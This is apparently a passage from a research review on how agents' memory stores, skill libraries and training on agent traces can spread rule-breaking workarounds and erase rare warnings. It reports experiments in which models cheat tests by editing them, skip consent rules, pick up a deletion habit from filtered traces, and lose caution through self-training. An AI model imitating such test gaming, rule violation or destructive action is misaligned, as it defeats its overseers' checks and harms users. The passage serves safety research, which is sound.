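| Successes that pass the process check | 560 | 28 | 5% |
| All runs that pass the process check | about 838 | 30 | 3.6% |

In the example, storing only successful runs raises the share that broke a rule from 15% to 20%, so rule-breaking looks more common in the store than it was. The share rises because 93% of the runs that broke a rule succeeded, compared with 66% of the runs that kept to the rules. If violations had no effect on success, the share would stay at 15%.

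The process check lowers the share to 5%. In the formal model above, a rare workaround would spread under the success-only rule if agents copied their records more than about 71% of the time, but with the process check it could not spread at any copying rate.

But this assumes that the check misses violations at random. If it catches most kinds but never recognizes a skipped checksum, every successful run with a skipped checksum enters the store. The overall share of violations may still look low, but agents can copy the skipped checksum from those runs, and nobody will catch it.

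### Completion and compliance

How often do successful runs break rules in practice? Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, gave three web agents 375 tasks with 3,057 policies attached, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Along with the ordinary completion rate, they report completion under policy:

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of times it violated policy on that task. The last factor is 1 only if there were no violations. The agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of completed tasks involved one. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, and newer models complete far more tasks, so the gap between the two rates matters more here than the rates themselves.

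One of the three, Agent Workflow Memory, broke consent rules 37 times, compared with four for an agent called WorkArena-Legacy. Levy and colleagues conjecture that learning from experience helps Agent Workflow Memory advance tasks while it routinely skips asking the user. That would closely match the checksum case, but the evidence is weak. By their figures, Agent Workflow Memory broke a policy in about 41% of the tasks it completed, and WorkArena-Legacy did so in about 42%. They also compared different agents, whereas testing the conjecture would require comparing one agent with and without its memory.

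In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right final state through a violation. They had three models handle simulated airline and retail customers, and counted a run that reached the right final state as a success only if it also passed six checks. Four procedural checks test whether the agent followed policy, described policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data accurately. The other two test whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. These are the success rates, in percent, before and after the checks.

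| Model | Retail, before | Retail, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt by this standard. Most of the runs in a store of Mistral's successful retail runs would have something wrong in them. But the standard is broad and also counts errors that aren't workarounds, such as misquoting a baggage rule. In the airline tasks, disallowed actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, which works out to roughly one in ten of its successes.

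Newer systems look better on a different benchmark. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 555 tasks in customer support, travel, retail and other business areas. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents avoided everything prohibited in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. At least 73% of the failures were incomplete or faulty work without a prohibited act. However, the benchmark counts a skipped required step as missing work, so a trial in which the agent skipped a checksum could still be among the 91.2%.

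Banerjee and colleagues also found that grading only the agent's final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for four systems. In one run, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled, revealed the mistake.

No task in Unfinished-Bench, the workplace test by Lee and colleagues, can be completed without breaking a rule, so a store that admitted only completed runs from it would contain only violations. Most real work is probably closer to CRM-Agent-Bench, where every task has a solution that obeys the rules. But exceptions tend to arise when a rule keeps the agent from reaching its goal, as on the night of the restore, and a success filter is least reliable in those cases.

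### How a skill library drifts

Even a careful admission rule is usually applied to one change at a time. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) studied what many such changes do to a library. In their system, a weaker "student" agent attempts a task. If the student fails, a stronger "teacher" attempts it, and a third agent compares the two runs and writes a patch to the shared skill file. The student then tries again with up to three versions of the patch, and the system keeps a patch only if the student succeeds with it.

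Each patch has four parts:

p = (title, content, why, trace)

The content is the instruction, "why" gives the reason, and "trace" links to the runs that prompted it. An edit history records every patch and the decision to add, modify, delete or skip. Before changing a rule, the third agent can look up the runs behind earlier edits.

Shi and colleagues found three kinds of drift when this history was missing. In case-specific drift, each edit pulls a rule toward the latest example. For instance, one rule about extracting numbers from documents changed to keep units, then to drop units already stated in the question, then again for currency symbols. Each edit was reasonable, but the agent making it could not see the cases that had prompted the earlier edits.

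In skill-bloat drift, the library fills with fixes that are correct but too narrow to reuse, such as repairs tied to particular spreadsheet cells. In destructive-update drift, an update overwrites something useful. For example, one update changed a rule for calculating bonuses across income tiers into general advice to write executable code. The change fixed a later failure but weakened the earlier skill.

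With the edit history, the smaller student model averaged 66.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.7% without it and 43.5% with no skills. The library also shrank from 85 rules to 38, but nearly all of the reduction came from one spreadsheet benchmark, where 50 rules became six. On a mathematics benchmark, the score doubled from 27.4% to 54.8% although the library lost only one rule, so a shorter library cannot fully explain the gains. Each score comes from a single evaluation run.

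SKILL-KD tests a patch on the task that prompted it but not on earlier tasks, so a destructive update can pass. The test also checks only whether the task succeeds, so the checksum note would pass if the student's next restore worked.

### Judging the process

A developer can have a program or a language model check how the agent did the task. Programs are safer when records clearly show whether the agent followed the rule. Lee and colleagues detect violations from tool logs and the state of the server, and ignore the agent's own report, which often left the violation out. A few lines of code could confirm that the agent verified a checksum before the restore. Somebody has to write a check for each rule and update it when the rule changes. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks from procedure manuals and validates them with a logic solver, which may reduce this work. None of the six models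 it tested on 285 tasks reached very high compliance.

A language model can judge rules that are hard to express in code. In the study by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 was the judge, and people confirmed 134 of a sample of 150 errors it reported. They also confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes it found in the airline tasks. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many violations it missed, so we can't use them to check whether the 80% in the illustration is realistic. The judge also had the correct answers to the tasks, which it would not have in live use, and it could apply only written policies.

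Another risk is that agents, or the stores they learn from, may adapt to the judge. *PROBE* (2026) trained a separate auditor to find policy violations in agents' runs, using a language model to score its findings. The training led to over-optimization, in which a system earns higher scores without getting better at the real task. An admission rule does not train anything by itself, but if agents copy the runs the judge admits, those it wrongly admits could similarly become more common.

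### Failures and human approval

A store that keeps only successful runs also loses correct refusals, such as stopping at a corrupt backup, which later agents need as examples. Some of the 300 failures in the illustration would be plain mistakes, but 290 broke no rule. Applying the process check to all runs would keep most of the failures and lower the share of violations in the store to 3.6%. But about a third of the store would then be failed runs, and in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, storing every run made two of the agents less accurate. Failures therefore need a label describing what went wrong or why the agent stopped. If a later summary omits the label, agents can mistake a failure for an example to follow.

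SKILL-KD provides some evidence that failures are useful. About 39% of the patches it kept came from tasks that the teacher had also failed, with the share ranging from 0% on household chores to 100% on mathematics. When the student learned only from its own failures, it still scored 60.1%, but its library grew to 96 rules. These results concern task skills, and no comparable test shows whether a recorded violation labelled as a warning makes agents follow the rule.

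Human approval is the obvious way to check whether a run stayed within its permissions, since operators know what they allowed. The best-known figures in its favor come from SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, in which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points and skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. These figures compare skills by origin, so they don't isolate the effect of having a person approve an agent's draft. They also measure success rather than permission, and a person under pressure to finish a job may like a workaround as much as an agent does.

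The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. In the illustration, reviewing every successful run would mean reading 700 runs. Reviewers could instead read only the 140 successful runs that the process check rejected. They would confirm 112 as real violations and admit the other 28, which were clean, but the 28 violations that the check missed would still be admitted. Reviewers also need the logs, because an agent's summary may not mention what the agent skipped.

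### Expiry dates and provenance

A system can apply an expiry date without a judge. This would have easily solved the checksum problem, because permission for one night can expire the next morning. Ding and colleagues note that an old memory can override what an agent currently observes because the memory isn't marked as expired. However, the expiry period has to start when permission is given and not restart each time the memory is used, as it can in GitHub Copilot.

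A single time limit for all records would also delete useful ones. A build command may stay correct for years, while a skill can become wrong as soon as a tool changes. It would help to distinguish, as Ding and colleagues suggest, whether a stored item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The record of the restore without a checksum is evidence of what happened on one night, and it could stay in the store indefinitely as long as nothing turned it into a skill. None of the benchmarks above tests whether expiry dates reduce violations.

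Provenance fields, such as who approved an exception and when, take little space, but the system has to preserve them whenever it merges or rewrites records. The best evidence for keeping them is the gains from SKILL-KD's edit history, although those gains measure success, not compliance.

SKILL-KD shows the "why" and "trace" fields only to the agent that edits the library, while the student sees just the title and the instruction. That works for a lesson about spreadsheets, where the reason matters mainly to whoever revises the rule. But with the checksum note, the agent about to restore the database needs to know that an operator gave permission for a single night.

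## Loss of rare warnings when models are retrained on their own output

A label showing who allowed an exception, and for how long, helps only while the record exists. When a developer trains a new model on traces from the current one, rare records can disappear even if nobody deletes them. Suppose in one restore out of 1,000, the agent finds that the checksum doesn't match, stops, and warns the operator that the backup may be corrupt. Traces like this show why the checksum rule exists, but they are the easiest to lose because they are so rare.

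### How chance removes a rare record

If a type of record makes up a share p of all traces, the chance that a random sample of n traces contains none of them is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one trace in 1,000 contains a warning, a random sample of 1,000 traces has about a 37% chance of containing none. If a developer trains a model on a sample without warnings, and the model reproduces the proportions in that sample, it will never warn, and its own traces will contain no warnings for the next model to learn from. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never roll a 2 again.

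A sample can also contain two or three warnings by luck, which makes the next model warn more often. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how these chances add up when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. If a sample contains λ examples on average at the start, the chance that none remain after k generations is very nearly

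exp(−λgₖ), with g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The first five values of g are 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.31. With one expected warning per sample, the warnings are gone in 37% of cases after one generation and in 73% after five. With ten expected warnings per sample, they are gone in about 4% of cases after five generations. Suresh and colleagues find that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it first occurred, and conclude that models forget common words very slowly.

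Most companies can lose their warnings while the average across companies stays the same. If many companies each began with one warning per 1,000 traces, after five generations 73% of them would have none and the rest would average almost four per 1,000, so the overall average would still be one.

The formula gives the chance that examples are missing from the data, which is not the same as the chance that the model stops warning. Without those examples, the model may still warn about a corrupt backup because of related examples or something it learned in earlier training.

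### What a success filter adds

A filter that favors successful runs tends to reject runs in which an agent rightly stopped because a backup was corrupt. Suppose the filter keeps runs with warnings at half the rate of other runs, and the developer still collects 1,000 traces each time. The expected number of warnings then halves with each generation. The table shows the chance that no warnings remain.

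| Warnings per 1,000 traces at the start | Filter | After one generation | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 37% | 73% |
| 1 | Halves the warnings | 61% | 98% |
| 10 | None | Under 1% | 4% |
| 10 | Halves the warnings | Under 1% | 81% |

At ten warnings per 1,000 traces, chance alone is fairly unlikely to eliminate the warnings, but a filter that merely favors other runs could. A filter that drops every failed run would remove all warnings that appear only in those runs within one generation. Storing failed runs with a label would help only if the developer also trained on them.

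### The original experiments

The standard reference on model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data and often varies very little.

Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token passage in the training set, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

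Training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on synthetic text lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, but these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

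Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. They also produced some text that the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to the sampling loss described above, and partly to the limits of models and training methods. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) adds that common ways of generating text favor likely sequences, so even a perfect model's output would contain too few rare ones. Shumailov and colleagues used one of these methods, beam search, which may have caused some of the loss in their experiment.

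They also prove that, with finite samples and no outside data, repeated resampling eventually leaves only one value. Each value's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so our one-in-1,000 warning has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. Borkar (2025) proves in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* that the same collapse occurs for much more general kinds of data.

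### Keeping the original data

These results assume that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added each synthetic dataset to everything collected before it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

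Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. A control experiment tested this by replacing the data with synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original data evidently mattered.

In a simple linear model, if new data replace old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If new data are added to the old, the error that generation i adds is proportional to 1/i², because each generation's data are a smaller share of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If the datasets grow but are purely synthetic, the added error shrinks only as 1/i, and the total still grows without limit.

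Later theory mostly supports this reply. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Even a bounded error can be harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops further data from improving a model, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues put the figure at 1%.

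Borkar shows that even a small, steady supply of outside data prevents total collapse. The models then match the original source on average, but individual models vary more. If 10% of each sample in the warning example came from the original source, the average would stay at one warning per 1,000 traces, but in the long run about two-thirds of the training sets would contain none.

The reply is a convincing answer to the prediction that models trained on synthetic data must become useless. But it holds only if the developer keeps the original data, and companies often delete agents' transcripts sooner than the notes made from them.

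### What a stable average can hide

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. The reviewers argue that developers can easily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios, but that the threat to rare cases is real. This concession about rare cases comes from a defender of the reply, since Schaeffer also helped lead the study of accumulating data.

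They distinguish population risk, the average error over all real data, from tail risk, the average error over rare cases only. If warnings make up one case in 1,000, then

population risk = 0.999 × error on other cases + 0.001 × error on warnings

Suppose a model gets 5% of the rare cases that need a warning wrong, and 5% of the cases that don't. If it then loses the ability to warn altogether, its average error rises from 5% to about 5.1%, which a developer would probably mistake for noise.

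Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar loss in their image experiment. They trained models on photographs of faces, and the error rose much more slowly when they accumulated data than when they replaced it. Even so, the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses, although they still varied in major ways, such as gender.

*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi et al., 2025) suggests why progress on rare knowledge can be hard to see. It assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−β) and that synthetic data contain only the k most common items. If a share π of the training data is real, the model learns the common items by about k^β examples. It then stalls until about k^β/π examples, when it has seen enough real data to learn the rare ones.

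If a tenth of the data is real, the total must be about ten times as large before learning of the rare items begins. The number of real examples required stays the same, so synthetic data in this model neither teach the rare items nor erase them. But synthetic data raise the score early, and a developer who stopped at the plateau might never reach the rare items. Wang and colleagues assume that synthetic data contain no rare items at all, but they also observed the three phases in an image-classification task.

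Even a separate count of rare cases can be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and accessories and the previous model's output, to which they added noise. Afterward, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other images into the classifier's bag category and moved typical bags away from the center of their group.

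By analogy, the number of traces containing a warning could hold steady while generic warnings such as "always keep a backup" replaced specific ones such as "this checksum does not match". None of these experiments tested this kind of text.

Averages over many runs can also be misleading. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines errors in a store that an agent writes for itself. In one setting with 220 runs, all but 3.6% ended at one of two extremes, so the mean would describe almost none of them.

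### Filtering what goes into the pool

Accumulation can also fail if someone filters the synthetic data before adding it. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider hospitals and banks that cannot share their records. Each can judge synthetic data only against its own records, so it may reject good examples of cases it rarely sees.

In their mathematical model, data follow a normal distribution, and the filter keeps the fixed share of new examples closest to a target. These examples are added to the original data and everything kept since. Without the filter, accumulation preserves most of the variance, about 98% on average with 100 examples per generation, according to a formula from earlier work. With the filter, they prove that the variance falls to zero at least as fast as some negative power of the number of generations.

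The original data remain in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it. Suppose a company keeps its first 1,000 traces, including one warning, and adds 1,000 successful runs without warnings in each of nine generations. The warning is then one trace in 10,000. If the company trains on a random 1,000 traces to save money, the sample has a 90% chance of omitting the warning.

A success filter, like the filter in this model, favors one kind of example, but the proof concerns numerical data and assumes that the preference never changes. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by judging data against a combined reference from several institutions, which did not have to share their raw records. A company with only one known warning could more simply include it in every training set, but someone would first have to recognize that it was worth keeping.

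### Rare facts, dissent and the habit of warning

The evidence is best for rare facts, such as a note that backups made before a certain date use a different checksum format. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested factual recall directly, because a model can write fluently and still lose facts it learned. For each paragraph of training text, they wrote five questions, each with a true and a false continuation, and checked which continuation the model assigned a higher probability. They added real text at each of six stages, but its share of the training data fell from 100% to about 15%.

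They also changed the training method to ignore words that the model already predicted with high confidence, since models tend to be most confident about their own text. Models trained this way retained more facts and could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse. However, the test covered facts in general and did not measure rare ones separately.

Retraining can eliminate a minority practice even when it is common. In the earlier example, 31 of 40 logged restores skipped the checksum and the other 22.5% verified it. Suppose a new model learns these proportions perfectly but always takes the most likely action. It then skips the checksum every time, and the next training set contains no verified restores. A memory system that resolves conflicts between records may also remove a written objection, such as the operator's complaint the next morning, because it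 conflicts with most of the other records.

Shumailov et al. and Schaeffer et al. both warn that losing rare data could particularly affect marginalized groups. That is a reason for concern about minority views, but a model can represent a group badly or lose a recorded objection without doing the other.

The habit of stopping to warn is different again, because it depends on the situation:

P(warning) = P(problem) × P(agent stops and warns | problem)

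Warnings may be rare only because corrupt backups are rare. An agent that stops at every corrupt backup is reliable, even if only one trace in 1,000 shows it stopping. Unlike the die that can no longer roll a 2, a deployed agent will also meet new corrupt backups. If it still stops at them without recent examples in its training data, new warnings will enter the traces. Traces in which an agent noticed the problem and carried on would be more worrying, because they could teach the model to do the same.

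The retraining experiments described here measured prediction error, variety and factual recall, but not warnings, caveats or dissent, so applying their results to the checksum warning is an inference. It is fairly safe to infer that examples of the warning will be lost from the data, since this follows from the arithmetic if the assumptions hold. The case that the model will also lose the habit of warning is much weaker, because it may generalize from other examples of caution.

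The nearest evidence on repeated summarization comes from the earlier experiments on agents' notes, in which rewriting removed the conditions attached to lessons. A caveat resembles a condition, so it could plausibly disappear the same way, but those experiments did not specifically track caveats or warnings.

A developer could measure the habit directly by giving every generation of the model the same corrupt backups and recording how often it stops. Counting warnings in ordinary traces would not be enough, because the count also falls when fewer backups are corrupt.

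## Training experiments on whether new models inherit practice from agent traces

A successor model that has lost a warning may still follow the runbook. It would be worse if the model learned the workaround, because it could then skip checksums at companies that never allowed an exception. Whether it learns the workaround depends on which traces the developer selects and what later training rewards.

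### From traces to training data

One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce selected runs. When another model, usually a stronger one, produced those runs, developers call the process distillation and the two models teacher and student. Distillation is now central to model development. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, leading models need synthetic data, meaning training data that another AI model at least partly generated.

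In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. In reinforcement learning on live use, the tasks come from users, and the score may depend on whether they liked the result. An operator relieved to have the database back would probably rate the restore highly even if the agent had not verified the checksum.

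Developers may also edit traces before reusing them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, forthcoming, dated 2027) gives the example of a coding agent that replaces an outdated function throughout a project, sees the tests fail, undoes the change and writes a smaller fix. To turn this run into a lesson for a student model, the developer drops incidental data and project-specific details and keeps the debugging strategy. That works well for debugging, but the same editing could remove the record that an operator gave permission for one night.

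### A verbal habit at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that the company has used its models' output for supervised fine-tuning, and describes a habit that grew from one model to the next. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced them to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

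OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt, so the habit spread beyond its original context, as the checksum note did. OpenAI thinks fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because some of the outputs used as training data contained the words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI does not report training a version without those examples, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

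To stop the habit, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words. A skipped checksum is harder to find than a word like "goblin" because the only sign of it may be a missing step. OpenAI was also describing outputs produced during training, and did not say whether logs from customers' agents go into the same data.

No published study appears to have followed a workaround from one organization's logs into a successor model. Such a study would need dated logs showing how common the workaround was, a list of the traces used in training, and two successors, one trained with the traces containing the workaround and one without them. Both would then be tested on the same restores. A developer could run this study privately, but publishing it would mean disclosing how often its agents broke rules. Researchers have instead tested parts of the process, mostly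 on small models.

### A small share of cheating

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. They used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. The model receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. The researchers count a run as reward hacking if

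R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0

where R_proxy is 1 if the test passes and R_true is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. Training uses R_proxy, along with a small reward for correct formatting, and the model never receives R_true.

The training traces came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated, unprompted, when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept every trace that passed the test, as developers commonly do, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, showed cheating. The filter checked only the result, so it kept traces in which the agent had got stuck and worked around the problem.

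Eight models first went through reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the puzzle. The models that had not cheated were then fine-tuned on o4-mini's traces before going through the same reinforcement learning. All of them started with a cheating rate close to zero, but several began to cheat within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

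Fine-tuning itself might have caused the change, whatever the traces contained. To check, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating traces and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout. This is strong evidence that a small number of cheating traces caused the change, though only for one model.

A developer who tested these models right after fine-tuning would have seen almost no cheating, because it became common only when later training rewarded it. Similarly, a few hundred traces of restores without a checksum might have little visible effect on a new model until reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing restores.

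In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 traces and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating traces. Three small models began to cheat sooner with the two larger shares. Two of them also ended up cheating less with the 5% share (about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger shares). The third, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% with every share, although it had stayed below 20% in the main experiment. It had seen more cheating traces there (about 190, compared with 100 at the 5% share), but they were a much smaller share of the data. The share seems to matter more than the number, at least for this model, though it also saw far more honest examples in the main experiment.

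The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the models could see up to three tests for each problem while the rest stayed hidden. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3% before any of this training and 38% afterward, typically by copying expected answers into the code. On the puzzles, the models had learned to disable the test instead. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. A model that learned to skip checksums might similarly skip other checks, but these models had trained intensively on one puzzle, and real training data is far more varied.

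### Working habits

Students also pick up ways of working that have nothing to do with cheating. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the actions of ten coding agents on real software problems. One was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student that its developers built by fine-tuning an Alibaba model on traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure how far apart two agents are, she used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

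JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the shares of each kind of action in the two agents' runs, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a set of actions is. The divergence is 0 if the two agents' shares match for every action and 1 if they have no actions in common.

The student-teacher pair scored 0.250, compared with 0.518 for models from the same family but different generations and 0.533 for one model running in two different programs. The student and teacher also shared their most distinctive habit, a tendency to create a file and immediately run a test.

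Both agents ran in the same surrounding program, which probably made them more alike. The comparison covers only one pair. It also leaves out the Alibaba model before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the resemblance came from the teacher's traces. The result still fits the simplest account of distillation, in which a student model learns its teacher's way of working as well as the results it achieves.

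### Sanitized traces

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher's habit of deleting things even when examples of deletion are filtered out of its training data. They trained the teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then produced 400 traces on unrelated tasks that never called for deletion. A filter discarded every trace containing the name of a destructive tool or any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "clean" and "drop". The student trained only on the remaining traces, which numbered between 64 and 245 depending on the training run.

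They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks where it could choose a destructive action or a reversible one, such as deleting a suspicious file or archiving it. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Part of this increase had nothing to do with deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose destructive actions 16.4% of the time. The teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, so their students acted before investigating and sometimes picked a destructive action. Dang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which agents could look up information freely and the simulated system carried out their actions. They also included a student whose teacher had trained on the original 150 tasks with every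 deletion replaced by a reversible action. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the teacher with random tasks | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the teacher with reversible actions | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the teacher with the deletion habit | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The comparison students' first actions now stayed close to the original model's, while those of the deletion-prone teacher's student did not. This makes it hard to explain the effect as a by-product of fine-tuning. In the simpler test, the effect also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But the researchers had deliberately trained an extreme habit into the teacher, and the students trained on very little else. In a more realistic test of shell commands, the student first chose the riskiest permission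 setting in only 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say could be noise.

The researchers could not find what carried the habit. They used a language model to check the filtered traces for any hint of deletion, but this removed only one more trace, and the habit still passed on. The actions in the remaining traces were milder than those in the comparison traces, so a student model that copied them should have become more cautious. The filter removed every trace for some prompts, so the choice of surviving tasks may have carried information about the teacher model even if each surviving trace was harmless. But the habit also passed on with the two larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

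When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete mainly after a particular phrase, its students did not inherit the habit. This result is more reassuring, but the teacher had learned the habit only weakly, so it does not show that conditional habits never transfer.

### Subliminal learning and shared base models

Dang and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, who named the effect subliminal learning. In that study, a teacher model with a particular preference generated data with no apparent connection to it, such as sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers picked up the preference, but mainly when they shared the teacher's base model, meaning the network before its later training.

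This condition suggests that the data contain no hidden message that just any model could learn. When two models start from nearly the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output may move its weights closer to the other's overall, which would also transfer behavior that the output never shows. Dang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results. Zur and colleagues propose another explanation, that the unlikely words or numbers a model produces are statistically tied to its preferences.

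Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student with a Llama teacher, so the two models came from different families. After training, the student's rate of destructive first actions was 9.3 percentage points higher than before. This is weak evidence against the shared-base condition, because training on random harmless tasks alone had raised the Llama student's rate by 15.2 points in the same test, and there was no such comparison for the Qwen student. One of the Qwen student's three training runs also ended well below the starting rate.

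A developer that builds each model from the last, or from the same base, would meet the condition for subliminal learning. If its current agents routinely skip checksums, the next model might pick up the habit even if the developer deletes every trace that shows it. A company that buys traces from an unrelated model would face less risk from subliminal learning, though its model could still copy any workaround in the traces.

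### Gradual decline in self-training

Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiments showed a sudden change after a single refund, also tested Absolute-Zero, a training method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. They used it to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they gave the models a benchmark of harmful requests and measured the share of safe responses. That share fell gradually over the whole period, though nothing in the self-generated data was explicitly harmful.

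They saw a similar loss in a computer-use agent that trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. The agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but afterward it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

These models probably lost caution because the training rewarded finished tasks and never refusals. They did not inherit a particular practice from their traces. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so the decline may not depend on the model writing its own tasks. The benchmarks mostly measured responses to harmful requests or risky situations, which is different from following a runbook. But a model that has become less cautious in general may be quicker to pick up a workaround from its records.

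### Countermeasures

Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways to stop the cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Countermeasure | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating traces before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalize cheating during reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Strict prompt against changing the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
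| Milder prompt against changing the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |

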